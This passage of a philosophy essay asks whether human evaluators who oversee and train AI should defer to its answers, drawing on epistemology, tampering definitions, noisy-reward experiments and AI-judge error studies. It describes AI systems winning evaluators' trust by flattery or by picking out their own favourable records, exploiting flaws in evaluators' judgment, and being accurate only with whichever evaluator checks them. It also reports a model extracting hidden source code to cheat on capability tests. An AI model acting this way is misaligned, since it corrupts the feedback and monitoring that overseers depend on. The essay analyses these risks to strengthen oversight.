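Lackey argues that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities. Suppose someone raised in a sect has learned to regard its leader as an authority, and the leader says something monstrous. The follower's best reason to reject it is that it seems plainly false, but preemption requires them to set that reason aside. In "Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert" (2021), Lackey turns to experts who use their authority to harm the people who trust them. For example, a doctor who abuses a young patient might tell her that this is normal treatment, and he does know more medicine than she does. Her sense that something is wrong may be her only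 protection, but preemption would require her to set it aside because he is the authority on that question. Lackey would have us treat experts as advisers whose word we weigh, not as authorities whose word settles the matter.

Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy worry instead that deference can displace the hearer's own good reasons. Suppose the evaluator correctly believes a claim because they have followed a proof, and the AI then confirms it. If the AI's verdict replaces the evaluator's reasons, the belief now rests on the AI's word instead of the proof, which looks like a step backwards. *Epistemic Deference to AI* adds that the problem is worse with AI, because a human expert usually has reasons the hearer could partly reconstruct, while many AI systems return only an answer. Lange's example is a doctor who stops considering their own medical reasoning in favour of a diagnosis they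 can't explain.

Zagzebski can answer that the evaluator still has the proof, even while it doesn't count, and can go back to it if the AI loses its authority. But this doesn't help with reasons the evaluator never looks for because the AI has given its verdict. Adopting the verdict also leaves the evaluator no better able to judge the next claim, while working through the proof might have enabled them to judge ten similar ones.

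Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption against the charge that it protects bad authorities. In "Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Source Sensitive Defeat" (2020), they hold that an authority's verdict is a *defeater*, a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. It defeats the hearer's own reasons about the claim, but not any reasons for doubting the authority. A patient who learns that other patients have complained about the doctor, or an evaluator who learns that the AI's record was faked, can therefore stop deferring without giving up preemption.

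This is a good reply when the evidence against the source arrives separately, as a complaint or a failed audit does. The sect member and the patient have a harder problem, because they doubt the authority based on what it tells them. But a preemptionist can allow for that too, since Zagzebski lets hearers use their reasons on other questions, and whether the source is reliable is a separate question.

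How much an evaluator learns about the AI from a disagreement depends on how good their own judgment is. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the AI is merely guessing and a 95% chance that it is right 90% of the time. They then disagree with it about a type of claim that they judge correctly 99% of the time. They would disagree with the reliable AI in about 11% of such cases and with the guesser in 50%, so the chance that the AI is guessing rises from 5% to about 20%. A second such disagreement raises it to 53%. On ordinary claims, where the evaluator is right 70% of the time, one disagreement raises it only to 7%. The evaluator can therefore discover that a source is bad by noticing that it contradicts things they know well, but only if they still ask themselves what they think.

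*Caveat usor* (2023) argues that we should never trust an AI blindly, however well it is built, because we could always be wrong to think it trustworthy, and that trust should come with enough vigilance to allow for this. Such vigilance is in tension with Keren's idea that trusting people means seeing a reason not to take precautions against them. The two can be more or less reconciled if the evaluator stops checking the AI's individual answers but keeps watching for signs that it has stopped being reliable.

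### Lange's four conditions

Rejecting preemption leaves open what a hearer owes to a better source, and the survey *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks whether any duty to believe experts remains. For AI, Lange proposes a total-evidence view, in which the user treats the AI's verdict as a strong reason and adds it to their own reasons. He turns this into a rule that the user defers unless one of four conditions for withholding or revisiting deference applies.

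| The user withholds deference if | Would a preemptionist agree? |
|---|---|
| The claim lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI | Yes, since the AI is an authority only within its domain |
| Evidence suggests that the AI has a systematic bias or keeps making errors | Yes, since this is a reason to doubt the source |
| A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees | Probably, since nobody can adopt two contradictory verdicts |
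| The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider | Not always |

The two views clearly differ only on the last condition, and even there they differ little, because Lange lets the user show the AI the new evidence and ask again, as a preemptionist would. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 claims and, for 40 of them, has a relevant document that the AI has not seen. If the evaluator can show the AI the document in 30 of those cases, the two views could lead to different verdicts on at most 10 claims.

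Lange's list also leaves out simple disagreement. In the running case, the evaluator disagrees with the AI on 34 of every 100 claims. If they have looked at the same material as the AI and have no sign that it is biased, none of the conditions applies, and they defer on all 34. Lange's definition of a contributory reason suggests that they should at least become less confident about these claims, which would be right if their errors and the AI's are independent. But his rule covers only whether to believe a claim, and its result is the same as the preemptionist's.

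Lange's view is more demanding about when an AI counts as an authority at all. He thinks few current systems would easily qualify. Developers would at least have to show sustained accuracy in the domain, provide for continuing reliability checks, and give users a way to notice when one of the four conditions applies. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, because they have a narrow domain and clinical validation, and clinicians have a way to second-guess odd results. A preemptionist could accept these requirements too, but Lange's account relies mostly on them. They make the developer responsible for providing much of the evidence, while the user mainly has to stay alert.

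Staying alert may be hard. Lange worries that AI systems don't show the signs that people use to notice when an expert is struggling, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is less true now that language models often print their reasoning and express doubt, at least where they express more doubt about their wrong answers than about their right ones.

### Two ways to inform an evaluator

The informed-judgment test asks what the evaluator would decide if they were informed, so its verdict depends on what they are informed of.

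Suppose first that the informed evaluator knows the facts that settle each claim. They would approve the AI's 90 correct answers in every hundred and reject the 10 wrong ones without needing to defer to anyone, so the test doesn't show whether an uninformed evaluator should defer. If deference were wrong because an informed evaluator wouldn't do it, patients would also be wrong to defer to radiologists. Applying the test to each claim separately would support deference on the 90 and reject it on the 10, but an uninformed evaluator doesn't know which 10 are wrong, so they couldn't use the result to decide when to defer.

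Now suppose that the evaluator knows only how reliable they and the AI really are. Knowing that the AI is more reliable, they would defer, so the test now clearly supports deferring. On the evidence view, that is the right result for an evaluator who has studied the AI's record. Unfortunately, the test gives the same result for an evaluator whom the AI has flattered, because the flattery has led them to the same judgment they would make if they knew the record.

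To tell the two apart, we have to test how the trust came about as well as whether it is correct. We can also ask, as we did earlier, what would have happened with a worse AI.

| How the AI won the evaluator's trust | If the AI is right 90% of the time | If the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| It showed results on 200 claims drawn at random | Evaluator defers | Evaluator does not defer |
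| It flattered the evaluator | Evaluator defers | Evaluator defers |
| It showed results on 200 claims that it picked itself | Evaluator defers | Evaluator may defer |

The last row matters because the evaluator is careful and the results are genuine. But an AI that got 500 of 1,000 claims right could easily pick out 200 of which 180 were right. The evaluator's trust then depends on a record that doesn't depend on the AI's reliability, so evidence selected by an interested party can be nearly as bad a basis for trust as charm.

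An evaluator doesn't know in advance whether their AI is reliable. Suppose half of all AI systems are right 90% of the time and half are guessing. Evaluators who defer to whichever system flatters them will be right 70% of the time on average, no better than judging alone. Evaluators who defer only on a fair record will be right 90% of the time with the good systems and 70% with the others, because they judge for themselves, for an average of 80%. So even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to want trust to depend on evidence, unless they can already tell the good systems from the bad.

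### Endorsement and legitimacy

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, draws a related distinction in *Legitimate Deliberation*. He asks what could lead us to believe an AI for good reason, and not because it is superhumanly persuasive. He says that Alice *endorses* Bob's beliefs on some topic if she expects that she would adopt them on learning what they are. This is close to the formula that philosophers use for deference. He calls the ideal that endorsement aims at *legitimacy*, by which he means the qualities that make reasoning actually good. He intends the term to cover logical validity and probabilistic coherence, but also the sense in which a court or a government can be legitimate.

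People can be mistaken about what to endorse. Someone trying to build a trustworthy AI might have it predict which outputs people would endorse and then search for the one they would endorse most. Demski doesn't think it makes sense to endorse the result. The search would probably find an odd case in which our ways of recognising good reasoning fail, because endorsement can go highest in such cases.

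Suppose the AI has a thousand ways of presenting itself to the evaluator. In 999 of them, the evaluator's trust follows the quality of the AI's work reasonably well. The last one exploits a flaw in the evaluator's judgment and wins complete trust. An AI that chose at random would pick that presentation once in a thousand times, but one that searched for the most trusted presentation would pick it every time. Demski mentions *quantilizing* as a partial remedy, which here would mean choosing at random from, say, the ten most trusted presentations. The AI would then exploit the flaw one time in ten.

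Rewarding an AI for approval during training creates a serious problem for the evidence view as well as for its opponents. An evaluator may rightly have learned that careful explanations and admissions of doubt go with reliability. An AI trained this way may learn to produce these signs whether or not it is reliable, which would make them weaker evidence. The same training undermines default trust, since the habit of believing people worked well partly because nobody was searching systematically for whatever would make each listener agree.

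Demski proposes that the AI try to reason legitimately at every step and judge how legitimate its feedback is before learning from it. Approval that the AI gained by manipulating people would not count. This would remove the reward for flattery, but only if the AI can recognise manipulation. Demski expects legitimacy to be about as complex as human values. He lists dozens of qualities that might matter, including that the reasoning stands up to attempts to disprove it and that nobody steered it towards a chosen conclusion. He hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy could improve it together with people, but he admits that missing a few kinds of manipulation could be catastrophic. One commenter on the post objects that people have conflicting notions of legitimacy, which could lead to quite different outcomes.

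### Reliance in Claude's constitution

At least one developer has adopted something like the evidence view as a stated aim. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that people will depend on AI for information they can't easily verify, much as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. For such trust to be appropriate, they write, the source must be reliable enough and the trust must be "suitably sensitive to this reliability". They want Claude to help cultivate an environment in which people's trust in AI responds to whether it is warranted.

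When a reliable AI wins trust by flattery, that trust meets the reliability condition but fails the sensitivity condition. The informed-judgment test couldn't reach this result by itself. But "suitably sensitive" leaves a lot open, including whether the person who trusts must hold the evidence. Most readers of an encyclopedia have never tested it, but they have good reason to expect it to be accurate because they know that it has editors and that other people would complain about mistakes.

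Suppose a developer makes its AI charming but releases it only after independent tests show that it is right 90% of the time. If an evaluator trusts the AI for its charm, their trust still depends in a sense on its reliability, because the developer wouldn't have released a less reliable one. An evaluator who knows about the tests has evidence through other people, like the encyclopedia's readers. One who doesn't is lucky that the developer was careful, and would trust a careless developer's charming AI just as much. The evidence view should accept evidence that comes through other people, but the evaluator needs to have at least that.

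Anthropic also offers a rule of thumb that it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. The rule works well in the running case. An AI can say "I am showing you my record so that you will trust me" without weakening the effect, but "I am complimenting you so that you will approve my answers" would probably annoy the evaluator, even one who then looked up the record and decided to go on deferring. The rule is less useful when the evaluator wouldn't mind being flattered. These standards also describe what Anthropic wants, and the company warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match them.

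Even an evaluator whose trust meets both conditions approves the AI's wrong answers along with its correct ones, and so rewards it for its mistakes.

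## The case for an evaluator who judges independently

Defenders of the third position, the *independence view*, hold that an overseer shouldn't defer to an AI when judging its work, because they treat the overseer's verdict as a measurement of the AI. Suppose a laboratory wants to check a new thermometer against an old one, but someone has rewired the old one to display whatever the new one reads. The two will always agree, so the laboratory will learn nothing about the new thermometer. If the new one is better, the rewiring has made the old one's readings more accurate, but the laboratory can no longer use them to check the new one.

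Kumar and colleagues built something similar into REALab, their test environment for tampering. It can store the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The environment repositions the first block each time it records a reward, so pushing that block makes the reading wrong only until the next reward. It never moves the second block, so pushing that one makes every later reading wrong too. Raising an evaluator's general trust is like pushing the second block, while talking the evaluator into approving one bad answer is like pushing the first.

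Everitt and Hutter also offer a definition that helps decide whether this is tampering. A developer who trains an AI on feedback relies on certain conditions, and the AI tampers if it influences its reward by making one of them fail. If the developer relies on evaluators to judge the answers for themselves, an AI that gets them to defer is tampering, however accurate they become. A developer who tells evaluators to adopt the AI's answers isn't relying on their independent judgment, so the AI isn't tampering, but the developer still loses the measurement that judgment would provide.

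### What deference costs in error detection

Suppose the AI is right on 90% of claims. Let *d* be the share of claims on which the evaluator adopts the AI's answer, and suppose this happens equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. On the other claims, the evaluator judges alone and is right 70% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.9*d* + 0.7(1 − *d*), or 0.7 + 0.2*d*. They object to one of the AI's errors only if they judge that claim alone and get it right, so they object to a share 0.7(1 − *d*) of the errors.

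| Share of claims on which the evaluator defers (*d*) | Evaluator's accuracy | AI's errors the evaluator objects to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 35% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |

In a thousand claims, the AI makes 100 errors. For every additional 100 claims on which the evaluator defers, they reject 27 fewer correct answers but miss 7 more errors. That is 20 fewer mistakes overall, but the two kinds of mistake often aren't equally bad. A pharmacist who questions a correct answer about a drug interaction may lose five minutes, while one who misses an error may harm a patient. If missing an error is more than about four times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the evaluator does better to judge independently, even though they will make more mistakes. Catching an error is also more valuable if developers can use the objection to stop the AI from repeating it.

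### How the reward for being right disappears

The evaluator approves every answer when they defer, which happens with probability *d*. When they judge alone, they approve a correct answer with probability 0.7 and a wrong one, by making the same mistake, with probability 0.3. At one point per approval, a correct answer therefore scores *d* + 0.7(1 − *d*) on average and a wrong answer scores *d* + 0.3(1 − *d*). The difference is 0.4(1 − *d*).

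| *d* | Reward for a correct answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled training with a checker that fails some correct solutions and passes some wrong ones. In their model, whether the AI improves or gets worse depends only on how much more often the checker passes correct solutions than wrong ones, which in the running case is 0.4(1 − *d*). The AI becomes more accurate if this difference is positive, drifts without improving if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. When they trained a small language model to write Python with increasingly unreliable checks, training switched from improving the model to making it worse at about the point where the difference crossed zero.

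In this model, partial deference only slows learning. According to Rad and colleagues' formula for late training, an AI whose evaluator defers on half the claims would take about 1.6 times as long to reach a given low error rate as one whose evaluator never defers. If the evaluator defers on nine claims in ten, the AI would take about 3.7 times as long.

But this assumes that *d* is fixed, and an AI can influence it. When *d* is 0.9, a persuasive wrong answer that gets the evaluator to defer 96% of the time earns slightly more than a plainly worded correct one. If the evaluator normally judged alone, the wrong answer would have to get the evaluator to defer more than 57% of the time to earn more. So the more an evaluator already defers, the less extra persuasion a wrong answer needs to earn more than a correct one.

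### When deference undermines its own justification

If the evaluator always defers to the AI, every answer earns one point, so the feedback no longer favours correct answers. The evaluator deferred because the AI was right 90% of the time. If the evaluator's feedback kept the AI that reliable, deferring removes what made the AI reliable enough to defer to.

When an evaluator starts deferring to an AI, the AI may not get worse straight away, because it keeps what it has learned even though training no longer corrects it. But if the developer also rewards short answers, the AI could drop the working that kept it accurate without losing the evaluator's approval. The subject may also change. If tax rules change, an AI that learned last year's rules will make new mistakes, and the evaluator will no longer discourage them.

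If the evaluator defers to the AI, the developer might not notice a decline in the AI's reliability. An evaluator who judges alone approves 66% of answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, but only 62% if its reliability falls to 80%. With deference, *d*, at 0.5, the same fall lowers approval from 83% to 81%, and under full deference approval stays at 100%. Deference therefore multiplies the usefulness of approval for monitoring the AI by 1 − *d*, the same factor as for training.

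The self-undermining argument fails when the AI's reliability doesn't depend on this evaluator's feedback. If the developer has finished training the model and no longer changes it, deference can't affect how it answers a given question, although deferring evaluators still won't notice if it starts getting questions it is worse at. The argument also fails if something else checks the answers. A forecasting system that learns by comparing its forecasts with the next day's weather will stay accurate even if every viewer believes it. So most people who use an AI can defer to it without making it less reliable, unless the developer also trains it on their approval, as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated users.

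Where the argument holds, it also counts against Lange's total-evidence view. *Epistemic Deference to AI* presents that view as an epistemic case for meaningful human oversight, because following it keeps people engaged with the question. In the running case, however, an evaluator who follows Lange's rule still defers to the AI on every disagreement. They may be quicker to notice when the AI is operating outside its domain, but they still reward it for its ordinary mistakes.

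### Training an AI on its own answers

Researchers have tested something close to full deference by training models on their own majority answers. The model answers each question many times, and an answer gets a reward if it matches the most common one. This differs from accepting every answer, because answers that disagree with the majority get no reward.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers. But on one challenging set of problems, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as its reward jumped. It had learned to print nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026)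 describes a similar case, in which a model answered "0" to both a question about a sucrose solution and one about a spinning wheel, even though it had worked out the correct answers in its reasoning.

Training succeeded early on even though the model got no information about which answers were true. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training step adjusts the model on many questions at once. Less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question itself. The errors from mistaken majorities point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the corrections from true answers share a direction. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the training step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

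An AI can improve for a while on feedback copied from its own answers, so the self-undermining argument would be too strong if it implied that decline must begin at once. But this improvement may not last. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continuing to reward a model for matching its own majority answer to a question pushes that answer towards certainty, even if it is false. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before performance collapses. A developer can find the right moment with an independent measurement, by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers.

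### Agreement that adds no evidence

An evaluator's approval may also matter to people outside training. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI might treat an evaluator's agreement with the AI as a second opinion. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers the value of agreement from a guru's followers, who believe whatever he believes. They are as reliable as he is, but a novice who has heard the guru's view learns nothing more from theirs.

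Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. The novice should ask how much more likely it is that guru and follower would both believe a claim if it were true than if it were false. This is the same ratio for the guru alone, multiplied by

P(follower agrees | guru believes the claim and it is true) / P(follower agrees | guru believes the claim and it is false).

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so this factor is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The factor is also 1 for someone who follows the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, if they follow him equally often when he is right and when he is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. An example is the evaluator described earlier who reached the AI's answer on a random three-quarters of the claims.

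In the running example, the odds that the AI is right are 9 to 1. Agreement from an evaluator who judges alone multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3 and raises the probability that the AI is right from 90% to 95%. If the evaluator defers on half the claims, agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.85/0.65, and the probability rises to 92%. If the evaluator always defers, the probability stays at 90%. The two numbers in each fraction are the chances that the evaluator agrees with a correct answer and with a wrong one. They also determine the AI's reward for each, so when full deference makes them equal, agreement is no longer evidence and feedback no longer favours the truth.

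An evaluator can consider the AI's reasoning and still satisfy Goldman's condition. Goldman describes someone who listens to an expert's reasons, looks for problems the expert never considered, finds that they can be answered, and then agrees. An evaluator who tries hard to find a flaw in the AI's proof also adds evidence, provided they would be more likely to find one in a bad proof than in a good one.

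David Coady disputes the general principle in *When experts disagree*, arguing that agreement from people who aren't independent can sometimes count, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. An evaluator who is good at choosing whom to follow might support his view. If they defer to reliable AI systems but not to guessers, their deference is evidence that the AI they follow is reliable. But this is evidence about the source, so once an outsider knows that the evaluator has chosen to follow the AI, further approvals add nothing.

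Independence becomes more valuable when there are several evaluators. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns voters who choose between two options by majority. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half and independent of the others, the majority's probability of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Nine independent evaluators who are each right 70% of the time would be right 90% of the time by majority vote, as often as the AI. If their mistakes were also independent of the AI's, the majority would object to 90% of its errors, whereas nine evaluators who copied the AI would be just as accurate but object to none of them.

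Real evaluators are unlikely to do this well. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and even distractions such as a noisy room. Suppose that a fifth of the claims are misleading, and that each evaluator is right on only 30% of those and 80% of the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time. But the nine together are now right only about 80% of the time, and adding more people hardly helps, because a larger majority is more likely to be wrong about the misleading claims.

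Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions of independence in *Independent opinions?*, and which one applies depends on the causes that shape people's opinions. An AI that every evaluator consults is one such cause. If nine evaluators consult the same AI before voting, their votes may amount to little more than one opinion.

### Whether an ignorant evaluator is worth having

In the running case, 900 of every 1,000 answers the AI gives are correct. An evaluator who judges alone rejects 270 of those correct answers, and almost four in five of their objections are mistaken. Training a reliable AI on the judgments of someone so much less reliable seems perverse.

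This objection is not decisive, because training responds to the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers rather than taking each verdict at face value. The evaluator approves 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the difference is 0.4 however reliable the AI is. If the AI were right 99% of the time, only about one in forty of the evaluator's objections would be justified. An objection alone would then not be a good enough reason to withdraw an answer, but training would still favour correct answers.

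Experiments on training with noisy rewards mostly support this. Wilson and colleagues show that if a checker independently reverses 30% of its verdicts, the expected training update shrinks to 0.4 of its size but keeps its direction. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a coding model with a checker that reversed test results 30% of the time. The model finished about two percentage points below one trained with correct results, though the true loss could be larger. Performance dropped substantially at a 40% reversal rate.

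People's mistakes are often less random than those in the study by Plesner and colleagues, who drew new errors each time the model was given a problem, so their checker had no lasting blind spots. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share of verdicts by a shared rule, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. An evaluator who marks down long answers because they are tiring to follow might do similar damage.

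Misconceptions are worse still, because they can reverse the reward difference between correct and wrong answers. For an evaluator with reliability *p*, that difference is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *d*), which is negative when *p* is below 0.5 and the evaluator does not fully defer. On the misleading claims in the jury example, where *p* is 0.3, an evaluator who judges alone rewards wrong answers by 0.4 more than correct ones, and so trains the AI to share their mistake. Deferring on those claims would do no harm. Judging independently therefore helps only where the evaluator is right more often than not, and evaluators who know they are usually wrong on a topic should leave it to someone else.

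### Believing an answer and certifying it

The evaluator may be able to hold accurate beliefs and still give useful verdicts. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. J. Cohen distinguishes belief, which is involuntary, from acceptance, which is a policy we choose. He asks whether a jury's verdict should state what its members believe or what they accept. Suppose a juror has read in a newspaper about a confession that the court has ruled inadmissible. She may be unable to stop believing that the defendant is guilty, but she can decide to base her verdict only on the evidence she heard in court.

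Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is neither belief nor mere pretence. Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance Without Belief*, makes a similar distinction, in which belief stays the same across contexts while acceptance varies. An evaluator could then believe the AI's answer while certifying only what they can establish without it. Similarly, a second examiner who marks a script without seeing the first mark may think her colleague is the better judge, but she still gives her own mark because the college asked for it.

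If the evaluator in the running case worked like this, their beliefs would be right 90% of the time, and their verdicts would still favour correct answers by 0.4. They would believe that most of their objections were mistaken, which is odd but not dishonest if the question on the form is what they concluded from the material alone. If the question is whether the AI's answer is correct, they would be reporting something they don't believe. The developer also can't use the verdict alone to decide whether to release an answer, or people would lose the 270 correct answers that the evaluator rejects.

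Cohen's distinction doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will have a separate judgment to report. The juror has heard the whole trial and only has to leave one thing out, but an evaluator who starts from the AI's answer may never work through the question, and then they have no judgment of their own to certify. Because belief is involuntary, deciding to disregard the answer may not work. It seems safer for evaluators to record a judgment before they see the AI's answer.

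### Who has to be independent

If one person can separate believing from certifying, an organisation can give the two jobs to different people. Doctors in a hospital might adopt the AI's answers while a few assessors judge some of the same cases without seeing those answers. The doctors would be right 90% of the time, and feedback from the assessors would still favour correct answers by 0.4. The trade-off between accuracy and error detection is severe for one person who does both jobs, but an organisation can avoid much of it by paying for more people. This suggests that an oversight system should include independent judgment, but that each evaluator is obliged to judge independently only if their role requires it.

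How independent judgment is spread across the evaluators also matters. Suppose each of the nine evaluators defers to the AI on a random half of the claims, without knowing which claims the others defer on. Each would object to 35% of the AI's errors, but a majority would object to only 17%, compared with 90% if none of them deferred. The panel's accuracy would rise slightly, from 90% to 91%, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would think the panel had improved.

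It is better to concentrate independence in evaluators whom the developer can identify. If nine evaluators in ten always defer, the tenth never does, and the developer sends each claim to one of them at random, the average reward difference is 0.04, the same as if all ten deferred on nine claims in ten. But a developer who knows which evaluator never defers can train only on that person's verdicts and restore the full difference of 0.4.

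One risk is that everyone will assume somebody else is judging alone. An AI might also learn which evaluator judges alone, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to tell its users apart. Training would then reward it for being accurate with that evaluator, but only for keeping the trust of the other nine.

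## Whether an evaluator can recognise a reliable source

An AI that is accurate only with the evaluators who check it will have an excellent record wherever anyone checks. Each of the three positions therefore depends on an assumption about whether people can tell such an AI from one that is reliable with everyone.

Under the accuracy view, an AI may induce deference only if it is more reliable than the evaluator, so whoever gives permission has to know that it is. The evidence view is stricter because the evaluator must be able to get evidence that would have looked different if the AI were unreliable. Even under the independence view, where evaluators judge without the AI, someone has to know how reliable the evaluators are, because their judgment helps only on topics where they are right more often than not.

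*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that recognising experts is a different task from recognising which of their judgments have authority, partly because people can rely on an expert without believing anything on the expert's authority. A preemptionist evaluator, who means to replace their own reasons with the AI's verdict, therefore has to recognise which of the AI's judgments have authority as well as whether it is an expert.

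### The novice's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject that they would trust, and no time to become an expert. They can still consider the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and whether other experts agree with them. The evaluator in the running case knows more than this novice, but can use the same five kinds of evidence.

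An expert's arguments help a novice judge the expert's reliability less than they seem to. They usually depend on many statements that Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. If one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more. But Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that smooth rebuttals show only familiarity and rhetorical skill, and that a well-prepared debater will seem more knowledgeable than a genuine expert who debates badly. Language models answer objections fluently on almost any subject, including those they get wrong. Goldman also cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, and training a model on approval creates much the same pressure to seem credible.

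A fuller explanation may not help either. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge dissertation that applies the novice's problem to AI, points out that if an expert's reasoning is detailed enough to be strong evidence, the novice probably lacks the expertise to recognise that.

Agreement from other experts counts as evidence only if their errors are at least partly independent. Levy argues that novices can't judge this, because scientists rightly depend on each other and it takes expertise in the field to know how much dependence is too much. Researchers can measure the dependence between AI models by testing them on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about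 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

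The table applies that correlation to the running case to show how likely the AI's answer is to be right when someone else has agreed with it.

| Who agrees with the AI | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody has been asked | 90% |
| A second AI, 90% reliable, with independent errors | 99% |
| A second AI, 90% reliable, with errors correlated at 0.56 | 93% |
| The evaluator, 70% reliable, with independent errors | 95% |

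So agreement from a mediocre evaluator who judges alone can be better evidence than agreement from a second excellent AI. Hossain and colleagues found something similar among AI judges. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, much weaker ones. Adding five weak judges to six leading ones raised the panel's information from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than a majority of the three models above (93.3%).

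Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because certifiers pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers think fundamental. An AI's credentials are mostly test scores and reports from outside assessors. Kim and colleagues found that an AI marking other models' answers overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones. It marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake, and gives no credit for a correct answer to a question that it gets wrong.

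An expert's interests are easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can reasonably prefer a disinterested expert to an interested one. An AI's evaluator may not have that choice, because training on approval rewards every AI for being believed. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is particularly hard for novices to detect.

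He suggests that past records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers because some questions become easier with time. Almost nobody today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outdoors there on that day will know. A novice who sees several such predictions come true can conclude that the expert has some special knowledge, without acquiring that knowledge.

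Track records can still mislead a community that relies on them too heavily. Huang's *Track Records* simulates scientists who estimate a coin's bias and can all see how well everyone has predicted past tosses. In one version, they also gave weight to the opinions of those with the best records. Their beliefs became less accurate than when they worked alone, and a scientist's standing in the group became a worse guide to accuracy, because the group settled too early on the opinions of a few members. *The emergent basis of expert trust* reports a more hopeful simulation, in which agents gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them and came to defer to them. The outcome seems to depend on how a group uses its records. If many evaluators all defer to whichever AI does best early on, they might make the same mistake as Huang's scientists.

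### What a record counts as success

A source's track record is its score on a particular set of questions under a particular marking rule, and changing the questions or the rule can change the score a lot. The three models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right on 92% of the comparisons in one dataset but 71% in another.

The clearest case of the marking rule's effect comes from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do. It tests them on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR then estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had from any other public model in the same set-up. In one task,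 the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treats the detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours (likely range 5 to 40) |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours (likely range 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts it as success | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. Someone who wants working software should count cheating as failure, but this is possible only when METR detects the cheating. Discarding the doubtful attempts isn't neutral either, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

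A simpler record can also mislead an evaluator about an AI's reliability. If an AI solves 700 of 1,000 programming tasks, passes another 200 by exploiting flaws in the tests and fails the rest, its test pass rate is 90% even though it solved only 70% of the tasks. An evaluator who hears only the 90% figure might defer to an AI that is no more reliable than they are.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

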